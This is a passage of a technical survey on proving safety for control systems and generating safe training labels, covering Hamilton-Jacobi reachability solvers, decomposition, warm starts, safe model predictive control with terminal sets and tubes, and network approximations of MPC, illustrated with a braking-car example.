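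For the car, the solution is the stopping margin, V = d − v²/4, when it moves towards the wall and V = d when it moves away. V is +1 at State A (10 m, 6 m/s) and −2.25 at State B, where the car would need another 2.25 m to stop before the wall. On the approach to the wall, full braking keeps V constant and every other action lowers it, so H = 0, as the equation requires. If a slope can reduce the braking by up to 0.5 m/s², the solution on the approach changes to V = d − v²/3, and the value at State A drops from +1 to −2.

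### Solving it on a grid

Few systems have a formula for V, so a program computes it at the points of a grid. The standard algorithm, which Mitchell describes in detail, goes as follows:

1. Choose a box in the state space that contains the unsafe region with room to spare, lay a grid over it, and set V = l at every point.
2. At each point, estimate the slope of V along every axis twice, once from the neighbours on the left and once from those on the right.
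3. Compute H from the average of the two slopes, and add a smoothing term in proportion to their difference. Without this term, false oscillations can grow until they swamp the solution.
4. Replace V by V + Δt · min{0, H}. This lengthens the horizon by Δt, and the minimum ensures that V never rises.
5. At the edge of the box, extrapolate V away from zero, so that no false safety boundary appears outside.
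6. Repeat from step 2 until V stops changing. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, stop when no value changes by more than 0.001 in a step of 0.01.

The time step cannot be much longer than the time the system takes to cross a grid cell. At 10 m/s with grid points 0.1 m apart, crossing a cell takes 0.01 seconds.

The first two steps for the car show how braking begins to affect the solution. At the start V = d, which does not depend on speed, so H = −v for every control and the first update gives V = d − vΔt. This is the distance left after coasting for one step. V now depends on speed, with slope −Δt, so braking raises H to −v + 2Δt. Each further step increases the benefit of braking until H reaches zero and V stops falling. At 6 m/s this takes a horizon of 3 seconds, the time the car needs to stop.

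### Reading pairs from V

After the solver has finished, labelling is cheap. For any state in the box, the program interpolates V between grid points. If V ≥ 0 the state is safe, and the action to store with it is the one that maximises the worst-case rate of change of V,

u* = argmax over u, min over w, of ∇V · f(x, u, w).

When the dynamics f are linear in the control u and each component of u has its own limits, every component of the optimal control u* is at one of its limits, and the sign of a slope determines which one. States with V < 0 are used as the unsafe examples.

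The formula for u* breaks down for the car at a standstill. There the gradient is (1, 0), so every action has the same rate of change, including full acceleration with the bumper against the wall. A look ahead removes the tie. In discrete time the equation is

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) },

where x′ is the state after u has acted for one tick. This is the form that Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, use with a neural network in place of the grid. An oracle can simulate each candidate action for the hold time and keep those that stay clear of obstacles and end with V ≥ 0. Testing all candidates this way gives the full set of safe actions at a state, so one table of V can supply a verdict, a single action or a whole set.

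### Full braking as a label

u* is −2 whenever the car moves towards the wall. It does not depend on the distance d, because the slope of V with respect to speed is −v/2 whether the wall is 10 m or 10 km away. A network that imitates these labels learns to brake fully whenever the car approaches the wall, which prevents crashes but also keeps the car from making progress.

A learner that fits a CBF uses the same label only as proof that a safe action exists, and the fitted function permits many other actions. With V as the barrier function and α = 1, the condition is the same as in the earlier filter example. It allows any u ≤ −5/3 at State A and any action at 100 m.

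An imitation learner therefore needs other labels from the same V. One way to get them is to run an ordinary driving controller behind a filter based on V and store the filtered actions. The labels then show normal driving far from the wall and braking near it. Akametalu and colleagues use the loosest such filter, which allows any action while V > 0 and applies u* when V reaches zero. Their proof assumes that the filter reacts instantly. In a digital version, V can drop below zero between two ticks, so the filter has to intervene while V is still clearly positive or look one tick ahead.

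### What the proof leaves open

The theorem applies to the exact solution of the equation for the modelled system. A grid gives an approximation, and its error can have either sign. For the car, steps of 0.01 seconds with otherwise exact slopes give V = 0.97 at State A instead of 1, which is an error on the cautious side. The smoothing term can cause errors in the other direction by rounding off sharp corners of the unsafe region, which gives the unsafe states lost from those corners false-safe labels.

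Mitchell measured such errors on problems with known answers. In the simplest one, a point drifts at constant speed towards a disc and can dodge sideways at limited speed, so the unsafe region is the disc with a pointed cap on the approach side. On grids of 50 to 800 points per axis, the average error at the boundary was below 1% of a grid cell. The largest error was around 20 to 30% of a cell and shrank much more slowly than the average as the grid became finer. On the coarsest grid, it occurred at the tip of the cap. These figures are favourable because Mitchell worked out the best dodging direction in advance, which allowed a scheme with less smoothing.

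A common way to handle error in the computed V is to require a margin. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, count a state as safe only if V ≥ ε for some positive ε. If ε is at least as large as the error in V, no unsafe state is counted as safe. Convergence theory describes how fast the error shrinks but doesn't give its size on a particular grid, so in practice ε is based on tests like Mitchell's. The margin also reduces coverage near the boundary of the kernel.

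A margin on V does not correct the action. Everywhere on the line from the tip of the cap to the disc, dodging left and dodging right are equally good, so V has a crease there and no gradient. The theory therefore uses the viscosity solution, a generalised solution that permits creases. Averaging the slopes on the two sides gives zero, which provides no steering direction. The labels jump from full left to full right across the crease, and a network that smooths over the jump will steer straight at the disc. Comparing V at the simulated next states corrects the labels, but the learner must still represent the jump or commit to one side.

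Errors in the model are more serious because refining the grid does not reduce them. If the solver's model has a flat road but the real road slopes, the solver labels State A safe with a metre to spare even though the car cannot stop in time. A large disturbance bound guards against this, but Akametalu and colleagues note that it can greatly shrink the safe set or leave it empty.

One proposal is to learn the bound on the disturbance from data. The difference between the observed motion and the model's prediction measures the disturbance. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses these measurements to estimate the disturbance at every state, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. This gives a range for the disturbance, for example two or three standard deviations either side of the mean, and the solver computes V for that range. The guarantee is then statistical, because the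 true disturbance can still fall outside the range.

While the system runs, their controller also checks how close each new measurement comes to the edge of the predicted range. If it comes too close, the controller sets the current value of V as a new floor and applies u* whenever V drops to it. The proof for this step requires the bound to hold only on the surface where V equals some level between zero and the floor, because the system would have to cross that surface to reach failure.

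### Growth with the number of state variables

A grid with 101 points per axis and n state variables has 101ⁿ points. At 8 bytes per value, one copy of V needs the following memory:

| State variables | Grid values | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 | 82 kB |
| 3 | 1.03 million | 8.2 MB |
| 4 | 104 million | 0.83 GB |
| 5 | 10.5 billion | 84 GB |
| 6 | 1.06 trillion | 8.5 TB |

Computing time grows faster still, since a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. Halving the spacing in six dimensions multiplies the memory by 64 and the computing time by 128. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of grid methods at six state variables. A car model with two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate already has five.

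Mitchell computed V only within three to six grid points on either side of the safety boundary, which cuts the work on a grid with k points per axis from order kⁿ⁺¹ to order kⁿ. However, the method must repeatedly reset V to a signed distance, which preserves the boundary apart from small shifts but destroys the values and gradients elsewhere. An oracle needs those values and gradients to choose its actions.

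### Decomposition

A larger saving is possible when the system splits into parts. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, consider states (z₁, z₂, z_c) with

dz₁/dt = f₁(z₁, z_c, u), dz₂/dt = f₂(z₂, z_c, u), dz_c/dt = f_c(z_c, u).

The pairs (z₁, z_c) and (z₂, z_c) are each complete systems, called self-contained subsystems. The Dubins car splits into (q¹, θ) and (q², θ) because its heading θ affects both position coordinates, but neither position coordinate affects the other. Two grids of 101² points then replace one grid of 101³ points. On a finer grid, the split cut one calculation from about 80 minutes to 30 seconds.

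Whether the parts recombine exactly depends on the shape of the failure set and on whether they share a control.

If each wall limits only one subsystem and each subsystem has its own control, the full state is unsafe exactly when at least one subsystem is, and the tubes combine without error. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, had already obtained exact reconstructions for systems whose parts share nothing. A standard quadrotor model for flight near hover has ten state variables and splits into parts with four, four and two. Computing the tubes for staying inside a rectangular room therefore takes about 208 million grid values (1.7 GB), instead of the 10²⁰ needed for a grid over all ten variables.

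When subsystems share a control, avoiding one wall can require an action that is incompatible with avoiding another. For example, suppose a Dubins car with speed 0.1 and turn limit 0.4 is heading diagonally into the corner of a room, 0.25 from each wall. It can avoid one wall by turning left or the other by turning right, and either turn uses up 0.07 of clearance from the wall being avoided before the car runs parallel to it. But the car cannot turn both ways, and either turn needs 0.43 of clearance from the wall it turns towards. The car has only 0.25, so it crashes from a state that is safe for each subsystem on its own.

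Reachability researchers call this a leaking corner. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) proves a condition that every leaking corner must meet. The method uses this condition to find where the recombined V may be wrong, then corrects V there with local updates in the full state space, without knowing every leaking corner in advance.

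**A box-shaped obstacle.** A collision with a box requires both coordinates to be inside their ranges at the same time, so keeping one coordinate outside its range is enough to avoid it. This takes only one subsystem's control, so there is no conflict even if the subsystems share a control. Chen and colleagues prove that the backward reachable set for each fixed time is exactly the set of states that are unsafe in both subsystems. If the subsystems share a disturbance, the result is conservative.

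Combining the subsystem tubes directly does not give the full system's tube, because they do not record when each coordinate enters its range. Chen and colleagues instead take the union of the fixed-time sets for all times up to the horizon. They prove that, without disturbances, this union lies inside the true tube, so it contains only unsafe states but may omit some. They also state that the union equals the tube if none of the sets is empty, but this condition is not sufficient in general.

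For example, suppose a boat moves forward at 1 m/s and can drift sideways at up to 1 m/s. A barrier 1 m ahead blocks the centre line and everything to its left. A second barrier, 2 m ahead, blocks everything from 1 m left of the centre line rightwards. If the boat passes the first barrier on the right, it cannot get far enough left to clear the second, so it must hit one of them. But for any single moment, there is a course that puts the boat clear of both barriers at that moment, even if it went through one earlier. The boat's position is therefore in none of the fixed-time sets, and so not in their union. The sets are not empty, because boats far enough to one side always hit a barrier. If an oracle relies on the union, its safe labels need a separate check, for instance by simulating a continuation.

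For systems that do not split, one can drop some state variables from each part and treat them as disturbances. Mitchell and Tomlin introduced an early version, and *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition* (2019) applies the idea to chains of overlapping subsystems. For a car with five state variables and k points per axis, it reduces the computation from the order of k⁵ to k⁴ or k³, depending on the split. The unsafe region it returns always contains the true one, so safe labels stay correct, but it can also label many safe states unsafe. For example, if the braking car's speed is treated as a disturbance, it can stay at its maximum forever, so no state is labelled safe.

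### Warm starts and local updates

A robot that explores has to recompute V whenever its map changes. A warm start begins from the previous solution, or from any other guess k(x), instead of l. The solver must then use the full variational inequality, because the shortcut in step 4 of the grid algorithm never lets V rise. Herbert and colleagues prove two results:

- For any k, the solution after convergence is nowhere above the true V, so it never marks an unsafe state as safe.
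- If k is at least as large as the true V everywhere, the solution converges to the true V exactly.

The second condition holds for the old solution when the problem has become harder because the obstacles are larger, the controls weaker or the disturbances stronger. If the car's brakes weaken from 2 to 1.5 m/s², the old V = d − v²/4 lies above the new V = d − v²/3, and the solver lowers the old V to the new one.

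When the problem becomes easier, the initial guess lies below the solution, so V has to rise. It usually does, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the solution. With the brakes restored to 2 m/s², the guess d − v²/3 has a positive Hamiltonian H at every speed towards the wall, so V rises. But if the guess is −1 everywhere, its gradient is zero, so H is zero and the solver stops immediately without finding any safe states. Herbert and colleagues found such failures only with unrealistic guesses. A warm start can also be slower than a fresh one. In one test with a reduced disturbance, the warm start took 213 steps and the fresh start took 110.

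When the oracle treats unscanned space as blocked, exploration is mostly the easier case, because each scan turns blocked positions into free ones. Starting the solver from the old solution then guarantees cautious labels but not full coverage. However, the solver can stop early, because values that start below the true V never exceed it at any step. Values that start from l are too optimistic until the solver converges, as with State B, which has a value of 4 m at a horizon of 1 second.

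The same reasoning applies when the estimate of the disturbance changes, and *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) uses warm starts in this case. More data usually narrow the estimated range of the disturbance, which makes the problem easier. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) starts instead from a candidate CBF, such as one an engineer might derive from a single emergency manoeuvre, and proves that the result is also conservative.

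Local updates reduce the computation within each step. Shih and colleagues describe earlier research that combined them with warm starts as a robot detected new obstacles. The new value at a grid point depends only on l there, on its own old value and on those of nearby points. A program can therefore update the points where the map has changed, then keep updating the neighbours of every point whose value changes. The result matches that of a warm start on the full grid if the old solution had converged and the program follows up every change, however small. Like the warm start, it is exact if the starting values are nowhere below the true ones. If the program ignores changes below some tolerance, the remaining error counts towards the margin ε.

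## What is proved about safe model predictive control

Unlike a reachability solver, model predictive control (MPC) plans from one state at a time and needs no grid. This is computationally feasible because MPC plans over a finite horizon, and most of the theory concerns what happens after the horizon ends.

### The finite-horizon problem

In discrete time the next state is f(x_k, u_k). From a starting state x₀, the controller looks for N actions that

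minimise c(x₀, u₀) + … + c(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + q(x_N)

subject to

- x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) for k = 0, …, N−1;
- u_k in U and x_k outside F for k = 0, …, N−1;
- x_N in X_f.

The controller applies u₀, measures the new state and solves the problem again. The terminal set X_f comes with a terminal controller κ. Every state x in X_f must lie outside F, the action κ(x) must be allowed, and f(x, κ(x)) must again be in X_f. Once the system is in X_f, it can therefore follow κ forever without failing. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang et al., 2026) adds a condition on how fast the terminal cost q falls under κ. That condition makes the system converge to a target, but the safety proof does not use it.

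The terminal set can be simple. For the braking car, it can be the set of standstill states, with κ = 0. For the Dubins car, it can be the set of all states from which the tightest left-hand circle stays in the scanned free space, with κ a constant full left turn.

Obstacles make the problem nonconvex. Paths to the left and right of a tree are both allowed, but their average goes through the tree. Solvers for such problems search near an initial guess and can miss a plan that exists. De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, saw this when using an MPC to swing a pendulum upright. In 4.2% of 1,000 random starts, the MPC failed but a network trained on its solutions succeeded.

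### Recursive feasibility

Suppose the actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} solve the problem at x₀, with predicted states x₁, …, x_N. If the model is exact, the system is at x₁ after the first action. Drop that action and append one from the terminal controller, which gives the candidate plan

u₁, …, u_{N−1}, κ(x_N).

This plan meets every constraint at x₁:

1. Its first N−1 actions retrace x₂, …, x_N. The old plan kept these states outside F, including x_N, since X_f lies outside F.
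2. The appended action κ(x_N) is allowed because x_N is in X_f.
3. The new final state f(x_N, κ(x_N)) is in X_f for the same reason.

So if the problem has a solution now, it has one at the next step, and by induction at every later step. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility.

The proof does not depend on the cost function, so the guarantee holds even if the solver stops early with a poor plan, as long as that plan satisfies the constraints. If the solver finds no such plan at some step, the controller can apply the shifted plan instead.

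The constraints apply only at each time step. A car moving at 10 m/s with a time step of 0.2 seconds travels 2 m per step, so a plan can satisfy every constraint and still take the car through a thin post. An oracle has to check the path between steps as well, or enlarge the obstacles to compensate.

### Many pairs from one plan

The same reasoning lets us label the actions in a plan as safe. Applying u_k at x_k takes the system to x_{k+1}, and from there the rest of the plan followed by κ keeps it safe forever. Every pair (x_k, u_k) along the plan is therefore safe, and so is (x_N, κ(x_N)). One solve for a 20-step plan yields 21 safe pairs, and running κ for longer yields more. If F includes everything outside the scanned free space, these pairs satisfy Lutkus and colleagues' definition. Each pair also has a hold time of one step, while the definition doesn't include a hold time.

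However, 21 pairs from one plan give less information than 21 pairs from separate starts, because they lie along a single curve in the state space and plans from neighbouring starts soon run close together. De Baecke and colleagues thinned their data for this reason, keeping 708,312 of the 1,189,320 points they collected. The pairs also move towards the terminal set, which often lies well inside the viability kernel, so the oracle needs starting states near the kernel's edge.

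### What the terminal set decides

With a 1-second horizon and no terminal condition, the solver accepts the braking car's State B (10 m, 7 m/s). The plan ends 4 m from the wall at 5 m/s, but the car needs 6.25 m to stop from that speed, so every pair on the plan is wrongly labelled safe.

Requiring v = 0 at the end removes the false labels, but it also rejects State A (10 m, 6 m/s), which is safe. The car can slow by at most 2 m/s in one second. Requiring v²/4 ≤ d at the end classifies both states correctly. After one second of full braking from A, the car is moving at 4 m/s with 5 m left and needs 4 m to stop. From B, the car needs 2.25 m more than it has, even with full braking.

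The table gives the shortest distance from the wall at which each version accepts a speed of 6 m/s. The correct distance is 9 m.

| Horizon | No terminal condition | Standstill | v²/2 ≤ d | v²/4 ≤ d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 m | never | 13 m | 9 m |
| 2 s | 8 m | never | 10 m | 9 m |
| 3 s | 9 m | 9 m | 9 m | 9 m |

Distances below 9 m mean false-safe labels, and distances above 9 m mean lost coverage. A controlled-invariant terminal set prevents false-safe labels at any horizon. The size of the set and the length of the horizon together determine how much of the kernel the oracle reaches. A longer horizon makes up for a small terminal set but makes the optimisation problem larger. Without a terminal condition, the guarantee relies on the horizon alone, and the length needed depends on the speed. At 10 m/s the 3-second version also produces false-safe labels, since the car takes 5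 seconds to stop.

### A controller without a terminal set

Lutkus and colleagues cite *An Auto-generated Nonlinear MPC Algorithm for Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance of Ground Vehicles* (Frasch, Gray and colleagues, 2013) as an example of safe MPC. Its controller steers a simulated car at 10 m/s around two obstacles on an icy road, using a model with 12 state variables, including wheel speeds and load transfer. The model describes motion by progress along the road instead of by time, so an obstacle becomes a simple bound on the car's sideways position at each point. A separate program decides beforehand which side to pass on. The controller plans 20 m ahead.

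This formulation does not guarantee safety beyond those 20 m, because its constraints apply only up to the horizon and it has no terminal set. It has a terminal cost, which penalises deviations from the reference at the end of the plan. Standstill cannot serve as the terminal set, because the equations divide by the speed along the road, which is zero at standstill.

This matters when the car can avoid a collision only by stopping. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the car can brake at about 2.9 m/s², so it needs about 17 m to stop from 10 m/s. If an obstacle across the whole road comes into view 20 m ahead, the car could stop in time, but the controller cannot plan a stop. The program also enforces the bounds only at grid points and runs a single solver iteration per control step, so a plan may violate the constraints slightly. In the simulation, the car passed both obstacles and regained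 its speed, but the controller's plans count as safe pairs only if a separate check covers how they continue.

A terminal condition could fix this by requiring the plan to end with the car driving straight at 1 m/s or less, with at least 0.2 m of free road left in the scan. A braking controller outside the road-based model could then stop the car. In practice, the car would not have to slow down, because each new scan of clear road moves the end of the plan forward.

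### Terminal sets from a value function

The last column of the table uses the kernel as the terminal set, which reachability can compute. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, require the plan to end in a state where the reachability value function V is at least zero. They prove that if V is exact and V(x₀) ≥ 0, the problem is feasible at the start and at every later step, for any horizon. The proof again shifts the old plan and appends actions from a control signal that keeps V ≥ 0.

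If an oracle has an exact V, the MPC improves its actions but not its coverage, since V alone already labels every state. V directly gives the most evasive action, while the MPC returns the action that best serves the task among those that keep the system in the kernel.

The drawback is that V has to be computed first. Wang and colleagues worked with a robot arm that has 14 state variables, far too many to compute V on a grid, so they trained a neural network to approximate V, and the proof no longer applied. They ran the arm past an obstacle from 100 random starting states. With a horizon of 0.24 seconds, it avoided collision in 80% of runs with the terminal constraint and 53% without. At 0.6 seconds the figures were 88% and 84%, because a longer plan covers more of the danger even without the constraint.

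Across five horizons, 83 runs with the terminal constraint failed. In 72 of them, the solver could not satisfy that constraint before the collision, although the arm was still in the set that the network marked as safe. This is dangerous for a controller, but an oracle that returns no pairs when a solve fails only loses coverage. False-safe labels would come from states outside the kernel where the learned V is wrongly positive. Requiring a margin V ≥ ε reduces that risk, but Wang and colleagues report that raising ε can make the solver unstable.

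### The predictive safety filter

MPC can also check an action that another controller proposes. Schoellig and colleagues describe the predictive safety filter, which keeps the constraints of the MPC problem but replaces the cost with ‖u₀ − u_nom‖², where u_nom is the proposed action. If a safe plan can start with u_nom, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the closest action that starts a safe plan. Recursive feasibility follows from the same proof as before.

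A CBF filter needs a function h that describes the whole safe region. The predictive filter needs only a small terminal set, such as one around a resting state, because it also covers states from which a safe plan leads to that set. This moves computation from design time to run time. With linear dynamics and linear constraints, each step is a quadratic program. With nonlinear dynamics, it is usually a nonconvex problem that must be solved within one time step. Model predictive shielding needs less computation because it simulates one fixed backup policy instead of optimising over plans, but it fails to recognise states as safe when only a different manoeuvre would work.

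If an oracle stores the filtered actions as labels, the terminal set affects those labels as well as the coverage. Suppose the proposed action at State A is to coast, and the time step is 0.2 seconds. With the kernel as terminal set, the filter returns about −0.33 m/s², the mildest safe braking. With standstill as terminal set and a horizon of 3 seconds, it returns −2 m/s², because only full braking throughout stops the car in that time. Extending the horizon to 4 seconds returns the label to about −0.33 m/s². A network trained on the 3-second labels would learn to brake much harder than necessary.

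### Disturbances and tubes

The shifted plan works only if the system arrives where the model predicted. A disturbance takes it somewhere else, and following the shifted plan from there may break a constraint. Even small measurement errors can cause failures. When Clement and colleagues tested an MPC on a robot arm that had to reach into a shelf, measurement noise of at most one milliradian in the joint angles and one milliradian per second in the joint speeds cut its success rate by 49 percentage points.

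The remedy is to plan with room to spare. The simplest method bounds how far the system can stray from its plan after k steps and moves the constraints inward by that distance at step k. If each disturbance shifts the state by at most w, and L is the factor by which the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states in one step, the bound is

r_k = (1 + L + … + L^{k−1}) w.

The bound grows geometrically when L is above 1. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) gives an example with a drone that moves vertically. With L = 1.05, the bound after 29 steps reduces the permitted altitude range by about 31% and the permitted speed range by 37%.

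Tube MPC uses feedback to stop this growth. The planner computes nominal states z_k and nominal controls ū_k as if there were no disturbance, and the controller applies

u = ū_k + K(x − z_k),

where the gain K pushes the state back towards the plan. If this feedback shrinks errors fast enough, the difference x − z_k never leaves a fixed set Z. The tube consists of the copies of Z around the nominal states. The planner keeps the whole tube out of F, holds back part of the control range for the corrections, and tightens the terminal set in the same way. Shifting and appending then works on the nominal plan, and the true state stays inside the tube. As Alsmeier and colleagues point out, adding feedback does not by itself make the errors shrink. For a nonlinear system, that needs its own proof.

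The tube excludes some states from which the braking car could stop safely. Suppose unknown slopes change the car's acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² either way. Without feedback, the car can be 25 m off its plan after 10 seconds. If feedback corrects the acceleration by 4 m/s² for each metre of position error and by 4 m/s² for each m/s of speed error, the position error never exceeds 0.125 m and the correction never exceeds 0.64 m/s². That leaves 1.36 m/s² of braking for the plan, so the car needs about 13.3 m to stop from 6 m/s. With the best controller, it needs 12 m under the same disturbance. At that speed, the tube therefore excludes a strip about 1.3 m wide along the edge of the kernel.

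### When a network replaces the solver

A trained network can replace an MPC that is too slow to run at every time step, but the proofs above are about the MPC, not the network. In 2018, Hertneck and colleagues proposed extending them to the network by treating its error as a disturbance. They designed the MPC to tolerate any error up to a bound ε and trained a network whose error stays within that bound. They tested the bound statistically, on random samples. Alsmeier and colleagues replaced this test with a condition on the training data.

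If the network's action differs from the MPC's by at most ε, the next state differs by at most L_u ε, where L_u measures how strongly the control affects the next state. A robust MPC designed for disturbances of this size stays recursively feasible.

**The terminal set.** A small shift in the next state can grow by a factor L^{N−1} by the end of the old plan, so the plan may now end just outside X_f. The design therefore needs a larger set around X_f, from which the terminal controller returns to X_f in one step. If X_f is the set where q ≤ a and the larger set is where q ≤ b, the error has to satisfy

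L_u ε ≤ (b − a)/(L_q L^{N−1}),

where L_q bounds the slope of q. A long horizon makes this condition very strict when L is above 1.

**From training error to error everywhere.** Suppose the network is within ε_D of the MPC at every training state, the MPC's action changes with slope at most L_MPC, and the network's with slope at most L_NN. At a distance r from a training state, the two differ by at most ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN) r. The error therefore stays below ε if every state has a training state within

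δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN)

and the MPC's action varies smoothly between them. Where the action has kinks or breaks, the smoothness fails. Alsmeier and colleagues assume that such states fill no volume and that some continuously distributed noise acts on the system, so that it lands on one of them with probability zero. Under these conditions, the network keeps the MPC's guarantees with probability one.

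Alsmeier and colleagues applied this to a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables. With ε = 0.05, ε_D = 0.01 and slopes of 3.15 and 3.5, δ was 0.006, and covering the state space took 6.4 million MPC solutions. At an average of 20.7 milliseconds per solution, that is about 37 hours of computing. Evaluating the trained network took 0.59 milliseconds. Its largest error in 16,000 test evaluations was below 0.001, far smaller than required, and it violated no constraints. The weakest part of the argument is the slope of the MPC's action, which they estimated from finite differences at 10,000 states. This estimate could miss a steeper slope between those states.

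Obstacles cause a deeper problem because they make the action jump. Suppose it jumps by J across some surface, for example from full left to full right in front of a post. The data condition puts training states within δ of the surface on both sides, at most 2δ apart. The network's output has to change by at least J − 2ε_D between them. With slope at most L_NN, this is possible only if J is below 2ε, so no network meets the conditions for a larger jump. A continuous network is wrong in a band around the surface, which has volume even though the surface does not.

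Alsmeier and colleagues always follow one branch of solutions, such as passing on the left, which avoids jumps while that branch exists. But a vehicle that cannot stop is sometimes too far to the right to pass on the left. Near the tip of the region where a collision is unavoidable, only steering fully left is safe on one side and only steering fully right is safe on the other, so every safe controller jumps there.

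### Two right answers

Even away from such places, a solver may return "left" at one state and "right" at the next, depending on its initial guess. A network trained with squared error learns the average of these answers. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues point out in *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (2025) that this average can be far from every correct answer, and that more data does not help.

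They avoid it by learning costs before actions. The optimal cost at a state is a single number even when two actions achieve it. Their method has two stages:

1. Solve the MPC problem at many states, record the optimal cost of each, and train a network V̂ to predict it.
2. Train the policy π to minimise c(x, π(x)) + V̂(f(x, π(x))), the cost of its action plus the predicted cost from the next state.

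Milios and colleagues prove that the policy's action approaches the set of optimal actions as the number of training states grows, up to the error in V̂. Their MPC penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them, because V̂ needs finite costs on both sides of the constraint boundary, and they tighten the constraints to compensate. Swerving to either side of an obstacle scores well, and driving straight at it scores badly, but a continuous policy must still switch from left to right somewhere. Where a jump is unavoidable, the method can narrow the band of states in which the policy acts dangerously but can't remove it.

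*Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores an action without approximating the cost. It fixes the learner's steering as the first move, solves the MPC problem for the rest of the horizon and measures how much the total cost rises. This requires another optimisation for every action scored, and the state constraints are also soft. De Baecke and colleagues keep the squared error and give less weight to labels whose plans take longer than those of their neighbours. This weighting doesn't resolve the conflict between left and right labels when both plans are equally fast.

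A learner that fits a control barrier function (CBF) does not have this problem in the same form. The Learning-CBF program turns each pair into a separate constraint, so it does not average the actions.

### Extra samples without extra solves

A tube provides labels for states near the plan with almost no extra computation. For any state x in the tube around z_k, the action ū_k + K(x − z_k) keeps the system in the tube, which stays clear of F, so the state-action pair is safe by the same proof as the plan. For example, if the car's plan calls for −1 m/s² and the car is at the planned speed but 10 cm closer to the wall than planned, the label is −1.4 m/s², computed with one multiplication and one addition. Such samples also show the learner how to recover from small errors, which the plan alone does not. Tagliabue and How (2024) use tubes this way to augment the data for imitating an MPC.

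Sensitivities can be used to label nearby states without a tube. When the set of active constraints does not change and some regularity conditions hold, the solution of the MPC problem is a differentiable function of the starting state. A program can compute the derivative from the solved problem with a little linear algebra and use it to extrapolate the action to nearby states. The extrapolated actions are not proved safe, however. In the filter example, the mildest safe action at State A is −0.324 m/s², and its derivative with respect to distance is 1.63. At 9 m, a metre closer, the extrapolation gives −1.95, but only −2 is safe, so this small error produces a false-safe label. For this car, extrapolating in distance always brakes slightly too little, because the true curve lies below its tangent. An oracle that uses sensitivities should add a margin or simulate each new state-action pair.

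Another way to reduce the number of MPC solves is to query the expert only where the learner performs poorly. In De Baecke and colleagues' pendulum problem, a solve took 114 milliseconds on average and up to 733. Their network also predicts the number of time steps left until the pendulum is upright, which should fall by one at each step. Where it does not, they query the MPC around that point. This matched DAgger with less than half the data and in about a third of the training time. This check measures progress towards a target, so it would not flag a fast trajectory that passes too close to an obstacle.

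### Training without expert solutions

Clement and colleagues train a network to propose a complete sequence of N actions without giving it MPC solutions to imitate. The training program simulates each sequence with the known model and penalises its cost, any constraint violation, and a final state outside the terminal set. Because the simulation is differentiable, the program can adjust the network directly from these penalties.

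The guarantee comes from a filter at run time. The controller always stores a feasible backup plan, and at each step it does the following:

1. Simulate the network's proposal and check every constraint, including the terminal set.
2. Accept the proposal if it passes and costs at most slightly more than the backup. Otherwise use the backup.
3. Apply the first action, shift the chosen plan and append the terminal controller's action. The result is the next backup.

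The recursive feasibility proof shows that the filter is safe with any network, even an untrained one, provided that the model is exact, the terminal set is valid and a feasible plan exists at the start. The cost test is needed only for convergence. In tests on a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle among obstacles and a robot arm, the filter accepted between 97.2% and 99.1% of proposals, and no run violated a constraint. Without the filter, 0.6% to 7.0% of runs did. Clement and colleagues checked the terminal set only at sampled points for the quadcopter and the chain, so the proof for those two systems still assumes that the set is valid.

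The accepted sequences also provide safe pairs, at 0.32 to 0.46 milliseconds per decision instead of the 12 to 35 that the MPC needs. Choosing the network's training states still required a solver. Clement and colleagues drew 130,000 starting states and used an MPC to discard those without a feasible plan.

They also trained networks to imitate MPC solutions from the same starting states. On the robot arm, these networks never reached the target without the filter, while the network trained without labels succeeded in 91.3% of runs. All the training states for the arm had zero joint speed, so the imitating networks had no examples of plans that start with the arm moving. In the MPC solutions, though, the arm was moving at almost every step. Shifting a solution to start at any of these moving states and appending the terminal controller's actions would have given a feasible plan from that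 state without solving the MPC problem again.

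## What is proved about shooting methods with obstacles

The guarantees of MPC depend on which constraints a plan satisfies, not on how a solver found it. Shooting is a common way to find a plan. It guesses the controls, simulates the system and corrects the guess. Like MPC, it plans from one starting state at a time and needs no grid.

### Single shooting

Diehl, Bock and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Direct Multiple Shooting Algorithms for Optimal Robot Control*, describe the main variants. The simplest is single shooting:

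1. Divide the horizon into N intervals and guess a constant control q_i for each.
2. Simulate dx/dt = f(x, q_i) from x₀ to the end of the horizon.
3. Compute the cost, the constraints and their derivatives with respect to every q_i.
4. Correct the q_i and repeat from step 2 until the corrections are negligible and the constraints hold.

Step 4 often uses sequential quadratic programming (SQP). At the current guess, SQP approximates the cost by a quadratic function and the constraints by linear ones, solves the resulting quadratic program, and takes its solution as the next guess.

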